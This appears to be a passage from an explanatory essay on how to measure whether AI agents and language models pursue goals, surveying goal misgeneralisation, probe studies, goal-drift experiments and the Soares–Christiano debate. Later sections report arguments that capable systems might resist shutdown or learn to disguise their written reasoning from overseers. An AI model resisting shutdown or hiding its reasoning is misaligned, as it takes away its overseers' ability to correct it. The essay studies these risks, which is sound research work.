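| Always picks left | 0 bits | 10 bits |

Always picking left is now the best policy, so it gets the highest possible score of 10 bits. The learner behaves as it did before, but its score falls because the calculation compares it with agents that already know left is the best choice. Next to them, its guess on the first trial looks like a mistake. The best single prediction is that it picks left 86 per cent of the time, which gives $10 \times 0.416 \approx 4.2$ bits.

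The habit gets 10 bits without responding to payment at all. If the environment never changes, the measure cannot distinguish a system that would follow the payment from one that would not. Variation between episodes provides evidence of the difference, as walls do in the corridor, but the experimenter has to observe enough of it. If she saw only one episode and left happened to pay, the habit would score 9 bits and the learner would still score about 4.8 on average.

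The learner's score also depends on what the researcher assumes it knows. If the rewarded arm varies but she treats the learner as if it could see which one it is, she gets 4.2 bits again. She should judge each choice by what a goal-seeking system could have known at that point. In the corridor, tries five and six are reasonable for an agent that has had four successes on that route and has only just begun to fail, though they look like mistakes if the observer assumes the agent knows about the wall.

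The habit would score 10 bits even if right always paid, because it would then avoid payment perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the measure rates systematic failure and systematic success as equally goal-directed. They suggest giving a negative score to any policy that does worse than chance. This distinguishes success from failure at a given goal, but it is harder to tell whether a system is succeeding at one goal or failing at the opposite one.

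### What behaviour can and cannot identify

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't answer it. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which says what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into a policy and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy,

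$$\pi = p(R),$$

and has to work out both parts. Any reward function will fit, because there is always some planner that turns it into the observed policy.

In the corridor, for example, the agent might want to reach the mark and choose its routes sensibly. It might want to avoid the mark and always choose the worst way to do so. Or it might want nothing and have a planner that produces these moves anyway. All three explanations predict the same moves under every arrangement of walls, so further perturbation tests would not separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy.

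Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds only a few instructions to that program, so the explanation that the agent wants to avoid the mark is about as simple as the explanation that it wants to reach it. A planner that ignores its reward is close to the simplest explanation, since it needs little more than the policy itself. They argue that a sensible account of a person is probably longer, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision. They offer this last claim as a conjecture, with mostly qualitative support.

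People still agree fairly often about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. An observer of the corridor agent can draw on similar knowledge. If training rewarded arrivals at the mark, she has good reason to doubt that the agent wants to avoid the mark and fails every time. The detour adds nothing to that reason, which comes from the agent's training.

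An observer can learn much more from an agent's behaviour if they can assume the agent is competent. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) consider an experimenter who chooses environments and watches an agent behave optimally in them. They separate two kinds of ambiguity about the agent's rewards. The first is harmless, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes what the agent would do. The second arises when two different sets of rewards would lead to the same behaviour in a particular environment, and the experimenter can remove it by choosing a better environment.

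One of their examples is a grid in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a cell $x$. It might care only about $x$, or it might also place a smaller value on a cell $y$ that happens to lie on the way. The experimenter moves the walls and finds that the agent goes to $y$ instead when $x$ is at least eleven steps away and $y$ at most four. This gives her a rough idea of how much it values $y$. If each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by a fifth, the rate that Amin and Singh use in their simulations, going four steps to $y$ rather than eleven to $x$ implies

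$$\frac{R(y)}{R(x)} \geq 0.8^{7} \approx 0.21.$$

An experimenter with complete control over where each action leads could work out the reward of every state to any precision. She would find the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between states, then use gambles between those two to measure the rewards of the others. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, and about twenty would be enough for 100 states and a precision of one hundredth.

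In another test by Amin and Singh, the choice of obstacles mattered as well as their number. The experimenter could only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid, where one cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best method misjudged some cell's reward by more than 5. After 25 mazes that a program had selected to be informative, the largest error averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. The program needed only 16 mazes to match random selection's result after 25.

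Even with these results, no experiment can rule out that the agent has no preferences at all, because such an agent might do anything, including what the experimenter saw. Amin and Singh assume that the agent behaves optimally in each new environment, but the corridor learner does not, since it walks into the new wall twice. To apply their results, the experimenter would have to wait until the learner had settled on a route, or include in her model the information it had at each step.

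An observer who knows exactly what an agent wants may still be unable to predict what it will do without knowing what it believes. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that has learned, for patients with and without a treatment, exactly how often good and bad outcomes occur alongside high and low blood pressure. It then has to advise patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value. Two causal models fit everything the AI has experienced. In one, these patients do well 80 per cent of the time with the treatment and 20 per cent without it. In the other, they do well 40 per cent of the time with the treatment and 80 per cent without it. An AI that wanted patients to do well would recommend the treatment if it had learned the first model and advise against it if it had learned the second.

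Bellot and colleagues calculate how far past behaviour narrows the possibilities. If $\Delta$ is the difference that the AI expects the treatment to make to a patient's chance of doing well, the observations imply only that

$$-0.4 \leq \Delta \leq 0.8.$$

This range is narrower than the full range of −1 to 1 but includes both positive and negative values, so an observer cannot rule out either recommendation. Experience in several environments can narrow the range further. But if the AI learns only that something about the patients has changed, but not what, its past behaviour does not rule anything out.

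The limits on $\Delta$ widen further if the AI is pursuing something that only resembles the intended goal. Suppose its own notion of health counts at least 90 per cent of the patients who really do well as healthy. The limits are then −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two notions of health are related, the limits are −1 and 1.

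## What experiments on trained agents have found

Researchers have trained agents that pursue something that only resembles the intended goal, and the agents' skill made the difference hard to see. In later experiments, researchers gave language models a goal in their instructions, then measured how much of their ability the models applied to it and whether they still pursued it after a long run.

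### Skill in pursuit of the wrong target

The CoinRun agent that Ward and colleagues discuss comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021). In training, the agent could earn a reward only by collecting the coin, and it learned to dodge enemies and obstacles on the way. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent kept this skill but ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent's abilities carry over to a new situation but it uses them to pursue a target its designers did not intend.

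A program generates the CoinRun levels, so the agent could not have succeeded by memorising one list of moves. Its detours around new obstacles were good evidence that it was heading for something. But as long as the coin is at the end of the level, an agent whose goal is the coin makes the same detours as one whose goal is to reach the end.

Suppose an observer thinks an agent is equally likely to be aiming for the coin or the end of the level, and gives it a 90 per cent chance of finishing a training level in either case. A thousand finished levels should not change her view. She then moves the coin, and estimates that an agent that wants the coin would miss it one time in ten, while an agent that wants to reach the end would miss it seven times in ten. A single miss makes the end seven times as likely as the coin to be the target, and a second independent miss makes it 49 times as likely.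 The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why two levels with the coin moved can be better evidence of the agent's target than a thousand training levels.

The agent's target depended on how varied its training was. Langosco and colleagues trained several agents, each with the coin placed at random in a different share of the levels, and the agents went wrong less often as that share grew. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that a little variety could be enough. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level also went for coins in the rest of it. Knowing how the training levels varied therefore gives an observer evidence about the target that she could not get by watching the agent dodge obstacles.

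Shah and colleagues describe another agent that is closer to the corridor learner. It had learned to follow a partner, and it keeps following even when the partner is misleading and following no longer leads to success. Following requires the agent to keep adjusting its path to information that arrives during the episode. An observer who had seen it only with reliable partners would see it adapt quickly and succeed, and might conclude that success was its target.

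Learning during a test can also change the target. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent called ACE that first trained on levels of the game of the same name, with the coin at the right-hand end. It then kept learning on the test levels, without any reward information from them, and reportedly came to pursue the coin. This appears to have been further training rather than in-context learning. Still, it is the kind of case critics have in mind when they call learning a confound, because an experimenter who saw only the agent's final behaviour would be wrong about what it had pursued at the start.

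### A language model and a useless key

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model whose activations researchers can inspect. They used square grids with sides of 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 cells and six wall densities, from open floor to mazes without loops. They generated ten grids for each combination of size and density and ran the model ten times on each grid, for a total of 3,000 runs. They told the model to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and each run ended after 1.5 times the number of steps in the shortest path.

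The model made optimal moves 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. Wall density had a larger effect, with every move optimal on open floor but only 66.6 per cent optimal in the densest mazes. Unlike the CoinRun agent, the model does not seem to have relied on the goal being in a usual place, since rotating or mirroring the grids made no significant difference.

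Arghal and colleagues then added objects to the grids. In one version, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it succeeded in every run. In another, they left the key but removed the door, so the key was useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent of them, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. In a third version, there were two equally short paths to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3 per cent of runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key (71.4 against 75.5 per cent).

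They suggest that the model may associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in its instructions. The instructions may also have contributed, because they included an explanation of how keys and doors work and a rule that the model must pick up the key before it could open the door, even in grids that had no door. In either case, the key influenced the model somewhat, and rotating the grids would not have revealed this. The effect was small when the key was out of the way, since 97.2 per cent of moves in the version without a door were optimal.

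None of this involves the disputed kind of adaptation. Arghal and colleagues deliberately let the model see the whole grid at every step, so it did not have to remember earlier moves, explore or update beliefs about hidden cells. Their results show that the model can find its way to a stated goal in many layouts, but not what it would do after trying a route and finding it closed.

### What the probes found

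Arghal and colleagues also trained probes on the model's activations from just before it began to reason. Given a cell's coordinates, each probe predicted whether the cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. On 11-by-11 grids, a small neural network classified 75.7 per cent of cells correctly and a linear probe 39.1 per cent, so the activations do not seem to store the map in a simple linear form.

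The probe correctly labelled between 83 and 99 per cent of the goal cells, depending on grid size, but it also labelled neighbouring cells as the goal. Its best estimates of the goal's and the agent's positions were off by less than two cells on average, even on the largest grids. It was worse at identifying walls. The overall accuracy of the decoded maps fell from about 75 to 60 per cent after the model had reasoned about its move.

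A model that is trying to reach the goal could still make a wrong move because its map is inaccurate. The researchers therefore worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's actual moves.

| Grids | Moves that were best on the real grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
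| 11 by 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 15 by 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Densest mazes, all sizes | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average, 57.9 per cent of the wrong moves would be correct if the decoded map were accurate. Arghal and colleagues take this to mean that many failures come from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But the decoded map usually predicts the model's moves slightly worse than the real grid does, and it should predict them at least as well if the probe read the model's beliefs accurately. Arghal and colleagues think this happened because they reduced a blurred position to a single cell. When they allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did. But that comparison is more lenient, because each extra position gives a move another chance to count as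 correct.

They also looked for plans by training a decoder to predict the next ten moves all at once. Before the model reasoned, the best decoder predicted the first move correctly in 41.5 per cent of cases and the first five in 7.3 per cent. Random guessing would get five moves right about once in a thousand. After the reasoning, the decoder did much better on the first move (66.5 per cent) but worse on sequences of five or more. The model's activations may represent a rough long-term plan at first and then mainly the next step.

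Decoding a goal does not prove that the model uses it, so the researchers also intervened. They took pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and had no best move in common, then copied activations from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, while copying all layers did. But copying every layer at the words that describe the grid is almost the same as showing the model the other grid, so it does not reveal where the model represents the target or how it uses that information. Arghal and colleagues acknowledge that the causal link between these representations and the model's behaviour is still an open question.

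### Having an ability and using it

A model may fail to reach a goal because it can't, or because it doesn't use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Let $S$ be the model's average result, $S_{\text{random}}$ the average result of acting at random, and $S_{\text{able}}$ the best average that a policy with the model's level of ability could achieve. Then

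$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{S - S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{able}} - S_{\text{random}}}.$$

A score of 0 means the model does no better than chance, and 1 means it does as well as its abilities allow.

The simplest task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error of about a tenth of the block's height. Two blocks chosen at random add up to 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest of five add up to 17.5. Suppose one model can measure well enough to average 17 centimetres but averages only 16. Its score is $(16-15)/(17-15) = 0.5$. A second model that also averages 16, but can't measure well enough to do better, scores 1.

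Everitt and colleagues estimate what a model could do by testing each ability separately. They first ask the model only to find the height of one block, and record its errors. Then they simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. The other three tasks involve dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one, the model is given the heights and only has to name the best division. In the next, it also has to build the towers, and in the last, it must also measure the blocks first.

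One study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, thirty times on each task for three, four and five blocks. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but seemed to fall a little short on the two tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task.

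In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each. Three of the readings were 9.65, 10.17 and 10.29 centimetres, much closer together than the typical error of about one centimetre. It wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it took no more and built a poor tower. Averaging four readings of each block would have halved the typical error. The model had evidently identified a better way to pursue the goal but did not use it.

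The length of the task does not fully explain such lapses. The Gemini models generally did better when Everitt and colleagues led them through the same steps one at a time, in a context at least as long, than when the models had to organise the task themselves. Gemini 2.0 Flash built slightly taller towers when told to "really go for it" and shorter ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what it could do.

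A model with a low score may still have a goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained their models to keep answers short or to finish quickly, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times. The score covers only the goal in the instructions, whereas a researcher using maximum entropy goal-directedness can search for whichever goal best predicts the behaviour. The score also requires a task that divides naturally into parts. An equivalent test of the corridor agent would check separately whether it can notice a wall, remember a failure and find the northern route, then whether it does all three when it needs to reach the mark.

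### Whether the target stays fixed

A re-routing test depends on the assumption that the agent is pursuing the same thing after its path is blocked as before. This is reasonable for a program with one fixed update rule, but less safe for a language model, because the goal is only part of a context that grows with every step, and the rest of that context can also affect the model's behaviour.

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues had language models manage the portfolio of an imaginary investment firm. The instructions told the model either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The researchers designed the stocks so that the model could not do both. At each step, which represented three months of trading, the model received new prices and bought or sold stocks.

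Researchers tried to draw the models away from their goal in two ways. They put pressure on the models through news stories and emails from unhappy investors or staff, none of which directly told the model to change its goal. They also gave models a temporary goal. For example, a model meant to minimise emissions might first have to maximise profit until the firm reached a certain size, and then return to minimising emissions without a reminder.

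If $\phi_b$ is the share of its budget that a model invests in the right stocks when nothing interferes, and $\phi_e$ is the share it invests in the test, the drift score is

$$\mathrm{GD}_{\text{actions}} = \max(\phi_b - \phi_e,\ 0).$$

A model that goes from 80 to 60 per cent scores 0.2. A second score measures drift through inaction as the share of the portfolio still in stocks that the model should have sold after the temporary goal ended.

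Under pressure, all four models drifted when the instructions merely stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the models that this was their only goal reduced the drift substantially. Even with this stronger wording, the temporary goal caused more difficulty. GPT-4o mini drifted considerably after pursuing it for 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps. But in the hardest version, which combined the 64 steps with pressure, it failed to sell what it already held, which gave it an inaction score of 0.72. When the researchers asked it at the end of each run what its goal was, it never named the wrong one.

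To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length. Nearly all the drift scores were much lower, so distance from the original instruction was not the main problem. In another test, they let the model finish the temporary phase and then cleared everything from its context except the instructions and the portfolio. Drift no longer increased with the length of the phase. The drift seems to come from the record of the model's own earlier actions, which the model tends to continue.

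A third test gives this explanation only weak support. Arike and colleagues replaced the model's past replies with meaningless strings, and drift scores rose with the number of strings. But a model that copies nonsense can't trade, and the scoring counts this as extreme drift even though the model has stopped functioning rather than adopted another goal. Most of the correlations between this test and the original drift scores were also not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

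These results give the confound argument some support. Information in the context can change what a model with fixed weights brings about, as well as how it does so, so behaviour at the end of a long run can reveal little about the initial goal. It is less clear that the goal itself has changed. A model that names the right goal while holding the wrong stocks may have formed something like a habit, as rats may when they keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. It may also have misunderstood what it was supposed to sell.

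### Drift in newer models

The research group's earlier *Technical Report* (2025) warned that the trading simulation was already too easy for the best models and advised against using it to compare future ones. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran newer models in it and found that the warning was justified. Under 30 steps of pressure, with the goal of maximising profit, every model except the older GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift. They scored the portfolio at each step, so that a model could recover from a mistake:

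$$\mathrm{GD}_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{right}} - B_{\text{wrong}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right).$$

Here $B_{\text{right}}$ and $B_{\text{wrong}}$ are the amounts in each kind of stock, so a portfolio with three quarters in the right stocks scores 0.25.

The researchers then made the test harder by giving each model a record in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 steps and having the model continue for ten more. In a separate test, a model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote its original instructions to make low emissions the goal, without adding a message to announce the change. The table gives the results for four of the models.

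| Model | Pressure in its own run | Taking over the drifted run | Rewritten instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | keeps its goal | returns to the goal | pursues the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard version | keeps its goal | continues the drift | pursues the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning version | keeps its goal | usually identifies the goal but pursues it poorly | pursues the new goal |
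| Qwen3-235B | keeps its goal | continues the drift | pursues the old goal |

All four models would look equally steady if judged by the first test alone. GPT-5.1 differed from the others when given the drifted record, and Qwen3-235B differed when the instructions were rewritten. Gemini 2.5 Flash continued another model's drift but abandoned its own earlier behaviour as soon as the instructions changed. Menon and colleagues also gave the models a later user message that directly contradicted the original instructions. How often a model sided with the original instructions poorly predicted whether it would resist drift.

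The last column also shows that whether a model's target stayed fixed depends on how the target is described. Qwen3-235B kept pursuing profit and GPT-5.1 did not, so only Qwen3-235B's target stayed fixed if the target was profit. If the target was to do what the instructions currently require, only GPT-5.1 kept to it. An experimenter would have to rewrite the instructions to tell these descriptions apart, just as an observer of CoinRun has to see the coin moved to tell whether the agent is pursuing the coin or the end of the level.

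Some of the apparent drift was probably confusion about the instructions. After GPT-4o mini had temporarily been in charge for 32 steps, most of the newer models invested new money correctly but did not sell the old stocks. In the test with the drifted record, GPT-5-mini performed much better when the instructions explicitly required it to use the whole budget, including the stocks it already held. A model that misreads its instructions may hold the wrong portfolio while trying to follow them.

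The effect of a drifted record also depended on the task. Menon and colleagues built a simulated emergency room in which the model had to put insured patients first, while messages and deaths among the critically ill pushed it to put the sickest first. After taking over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure, every newer model except Qwen3-235B largely returned to the assigned rule. The researchers think sorting a queue may be easier than managing a portfolio, though the models' own leanings about how to treat patients might also have contributed. Each experiment had only five runs, so the results are preliminary.

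### Changes in the middle of a run

Several of these experiments disturb an agent partway through a run, but none isolates in-context learning. In the two tasks where Everitt and colleagues had models build towers of equal height, each action had a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one. A model that tried to pick up one block might end up holding another, and would then have to reach the same arrangement by different moves. The model has to re-route, but it doesn't have to learn how its actions work, because it is shown where things are after every action and the chance of interference stays the same throughout. A planner that used only the current state could do just as well.

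Everitt and colleagues also had models build a tower from 15 blocks. The tower fell when it reached a certain height, and the models could give up or start again. Those that rebuilt more tended to have higher goal-directedness scores, except for the Gemini models. Rebuilding is evidence of persistence, but a model could do it by repeating the moves already in its context. The researchers raise a similar concern about counting a model's measurements, since language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output.

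Arghal and colleagues tried a setting closer to the corridor. They hid most of the grid, permanently revealed each cell once the model had come within three cells of it with a clear view, and gave the model a record of its past positions and actions. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls, retraced its steps needlessly and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, avoided the walls but made the other two mistakes. Both models concentrated on their current position and seldom reasoned about what they had already tried, though newer models may do better. The researchers could not separate a lack of skill from a lack of goal-directedness, so they left hidden grids for later work.

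An experiment on the disputed question could combine parts of these studies. The wall would have to be invisible, so that only failed moves revealed it. After two failures, the experimenter would give one copy of the model its full record and another only the instructions and the current view, as Arike and colleagues did when they emptied the context. If only the first copy changed its route, the record of failures would have caused the change. The experimenter could then move the mark in some runs and reverse the feedback in others to find out which outcome the new route served. She would also need to check beforehand that the model can find the northern route when it can see the wall, as Everitt and colleagues do with their separate tasks. Otherwise, a model that kept walking into the wall might have the goal of reaching the mark but be unable to find another route.

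## Which notion of a goal matters for safety

An experimenter may work out which outcome an agent's new route serves and still not know how worried to be. One language model might go around a wall because its instructions name the marked cell, and head somewhere else as soon as the instructions change. Another might return to the cell in every task, or interfere with anyone who tried to redirect it. In 2023, the AI risk researchers Nate Soares and Paul Christiano argued about which of these kinds of wanting should concern people.

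### Why long tasks might require wanting

AI systems were then poor at long projects, such as large feats of engineering or a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing, and they showed little sign of wanting anything. Soares thought these two observations were much the same. He defines wanting an outcome, in the behaviourist sense, as bringing it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He makes no claim about what happens inside the system. In an example he borrows from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to talk about its goals if it spat out an orange, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

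He argues that in a long task, the system can't see everything that matters and things keep going wrong. If each setback sent it after a different target, it would seldom reach the one it started with. Even a small chance of switching targets at each setback, which hardly matters in a short task, can make a long one almost impossible. Suppose that after each setback the system returns to its original target with probability $r$, independently each time, and that nothing else can go wrong. After $n$ setbacks, the chance that it has never strayed is $r^n$. If $r$ is 0.9, this is 59 per cent after five setbacks but only about 0.003 per cent after a hundred. If $r$ is 0.99, the chance after a hundred is 37 per cent.

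A system would not need to re-route if it began with a plan that covered every setback, but Soares has argued that such a plan would be far too big. A biologist who runs twenty experiments in turn, each with three possible results, would need a plan covering $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, sequences of results, even if nothing unexpected happened. Choosing each experiment after seeing the result of the last is much easier. Block's table of conversations is impractical for the same reason.

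This gives Soares good reason to think that a successful system works out its responses as it goes, but not that the target is the system's own. A critic replied that a person could ask a model for the best next step each time something happened. The model would then only have to answer questions about how to reach a target the person had chosen.

Soares adds that the target need not be the one used in training. People evolved to want good meals, warm nights and friends who admire them, and in the past these wants tended to leave them with many descendants. Aliens who watched early humans might have concluded that people wanted to spread their genes, and birth control would later have proved them wrong. One reader doubted that attentive aliens would have made this mistake, since people have probably tried to avoid pregnancy for as long as they have known what causes it. Even so, the aliens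 would have learned that wanting sex differs from wanting to reproduce by seeing cases of one without the other, much as Langosco and colleagues learned about their agent by moving the coin.

He expects AI training to produce a similar messy mix of targets that were only correlated with success. If such a system became good at overcoming obstacles, he thinks it would treat an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle.

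That last step depends on which obstacles the system can handle. A chess program wins against almost any sequence of moves, and Soares counts this as a limited form of wanting. But another critic pointed out that the program does nothing to stop an opponent who turns over the board, because it can detect only the position and can act only by making moves. Skill with one sort of obstacle is weak evidence of skill with another, so a long record of working around obstacles in software projects would not by itself show that a system would resist a shutdown.

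### Targets that a prompt can change

Christiano agrees that language models respond to obstacles. When someone asks a model how to achieve X, it can suggest a method, then another if the first one fails, and software can carry out the suggestions. But the model might answer just as well if the same person asked how to achieve Y. To test whether it wants X, one would have to check whether it still works towards X when asked about Y. If it doesn't, it has shown only that it is good at predicting the consequences of actions.

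In the corridor grid, the experimenter could tell a model to reach the marked cell, watch it get round a wall, and then tell it to reach the far corner instead. If the model reaches the corner just as skilfully, it has re-routed towards two different targets, and the experimenter chose both. Another participant in the discussion made a similar point about people, who can pursue almost any goal for a while without devoting their lives to it.

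Christiano thinks this matters because arguments for serious risk from AI assume that people can neither control what a system wants nor discover it by testing. If a new prompt changes the target, people have a good deal of control over it. He says Soares's argument conflates two claims: that a system that completes a long task must have wanted to complete it, and that a system that wants something will undermine any tests and safeguards that get in its way. The first is true by definition if wanting means steering round obstacles, but it doesn't support the second.

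Christiano expects more powerful systems to be more likely to want things. He thinks a system that earns high reward in a wide variety of situations is particularly likely to want reward, or something that regularly accompanied reward in training. A prompt would not have set that target and might not be able to change it. But he doubts that the length of a task has much to do with whether a system wants things. He thinks every new language model provides some evidence on the question, and that Soares should already have changed his mind a little, because models were getting better at long tasks without showing much sign of wanting anything.

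Soares's defenders replied that a want is still a want even if people can see and change it. One of them agreed that a system that wanted only what its prompt told it to want would be very safe. On this reading, Soares claimed only that success at long tasks goes with wanting, and whether people could control the wants was a question for later. Another participant also thought it clearer to define wanting without mentioning control.

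This is a reasonable use of "wanting", but it weakens the argument about shutdown. If the word includes pursuing whatever the current prompt names, a system can want something and still stop when a person tells it to. Soares needs another reason to expect the wants of future systems to be hard to see or change. His caveat about training is one, but he has to argue for it separately from the claim about long tasks.

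Another critic argued that a person can plan the destruction of the world without wanting it, and that other systems probably can too. One of Soares's defenders replied that such a person presumably has some other reason for planning it, such as winning an argument or writing a thriller. So even if a system can plan for X without wanting X, it might be unable to plan well without wanting anything at all. If so, a system that was good enough at hard and varied questions would probably have goals of its own, and answering questions might not be the main one. The strength of this reply depends on whether machines need motives to plan, as people do. The simplest corridor planner searches for a path to whichever cell its program refers to, and has no further reason for searching.

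### The model and the system around it

Part of the disagreement is about what "the system" is. Developers usually run a language model inside a scaffold, ordinary software that prompts it repeatedly, gives it tools and stores the results. A simple scaffold might prompt the model for the next step towards a fixed target, carry out that step, add the result to the record and repeat. The model alone produces one answer and stops, but the model and scaffold together may get round one obstacle after another until they reach the target.

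A calculator returns the same sum whatever is happening elsewhere, so it would be pointless to describe it as preferring one state of the world to another. If someone builds it into an automatic trading program, the program might pursue profit, but the calculator would still be a tool. In the same way, a model could lack a goal even if the scaffolded system containing it has one. Kenton and colleagues had to choose a similar boundary when they asked whether a thermostat, considered apart from its designers, is an agent.

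Where the target comes from affects how people can control it. One of Christiano's allies argued that engineers write the scaffold themselves and understand how it redirects the model. They can also read the intermediate goals in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. He compared the model to an employee who thinks only about today's job while a manager with longer-term plans keeps assigning new ones. Companies may pursue aims for many years in this way even if few people in them care about those aims.

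He cautioned that this described the language-model agents of the time and might not last. Engineers could lose this control if most of an agent's power came from reinforcement learning rather than from their own design or from imitating human reasoning. His main opponent accepted much of this and thought people would be in fairly good shape if models' written reasoning continued to reveal what they were doing, but worried that further training would teach models to leave out or disguise the most important parts. They therefore disagreed mainly about how developers would train future systems. Developers have since come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning for difficult tasks, so what was reassuring about agents in 2023 may no longer hold.

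A system could also become dangerous without any change to the model. As tasks get harder, developers have a reason to let the scaffold handle more obstacles by itself, because asking a person each time is slow. If they do this often enough, the whole system might become very good at pursuing an outcome even though the model inside is indifferent to it. The participant who made this argument was trying to argue the other side, and thought developers had plenty of ways to avoid this.

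It is harder to say whether an AI that only answers questions wants anything. Suppose someone asks it to design a fusion power plant and plan its construction. The AI never re-routes around obstacles in the world, so on Soares's definition it seems to want nothing. But a good answer requires it to anticipate what could go wrong and revise the plan before presenting it. One participant worried that its internal processes might closely resemble an agent's, with all the obstacles inside a simulation. Connecting the AI to machinery would then make it want something in the behaviourist sense, without changing how it thinks. This is a good reason not to rely on behaviour alone when judging what a model might do in a different scaffold.

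### Wanting by degrees

Soares says that wanting comes in degrees and that an AI can be partly directed at an outcome. One defender placed language models on a scale, with a bare model near the bottom, a model with a suitable prompt and scaffold higher, and people higher still. On this view, language-model agents already wanted things to some extent in 2023, and anyone who had expected AI to become more agent-like could point to them as progress.

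A claim about degrees is hard to test without a way to measure them, so one critic made a prediction. He gave a 70 per cent chance that by 1 December 2025 AI systems would be able to write novels that readers preferred at least half the time to a random novel from a typical American bookshop. If that happened, he was 85 per cent confident that systems as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Multiplying these figures gives a chance of about 60 per cent ($0.70 \times 0.85 \approx 0.60$) that writing long, carefully planned books would not require much wanting.

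The prediction's date has passed, but no agreed resolution seems to have been published. A blind comparison of novels could have settled the first part. The second was harder to settle because the critic admitted that he didn't know how to define "tool-like" in a way that Soares would accept. Another participant replied that almost the whole disagreement lay in this undefined phrase, and that science could not yet make it precise. The critic thought that people could still bet on it, perhaps by asking a random group of AI researchers to rate how much a system seemed to want things.

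Such ratings might not mean much, because a system can score high in one respect and low in another. An agent that gets round nearly every obstacle might drop its target as soon as a user asks, while a much clumsier one might keep pursuing the same target whatever anyone tells it.

### What a chatbot might want

A system can also pursue a different target with each prompt as a means to a fixed one. According to interpretationism, a view in the philosophy of mind similar to Dennett's, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) note that interpretationists may therefore hold that language models have beliefs and desires. On this view, very simple creatures can have them too, whether or not they are conscious. But interpretationists still have to work out which desires best explain a chatbot's behaviour.

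Suppose a chatbot translates a letter for one user, plans a holiday for another and refuses to help a third forge a prescription. An observer could predict all three responses if she supposed that the chatbot has a standing desire to be helpful without causing harm, and learns from each prompt what would be helpful. By the interpretationist's criterion, this explanation is better than two others. One is that the chatbot wants only to predict the next word. This is compatible with all three responses, but it doesn't help her predict them unless she already knows which words are likely. The other is that the chatbot takes on whatever desire a prompt expresses and loses it afterwards, which would lead her to expect the translation and the holiday plan, but not the refusal.

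The chatbot then has a lasting desire even though each prompt makes it pursue something different. Replacing X with Y, as Christiano suggests, would show only that neither was the lasting desire. To find that desire, an experimenter would have to look for what stays the same across many prompts, including ones the chatbot refuses.

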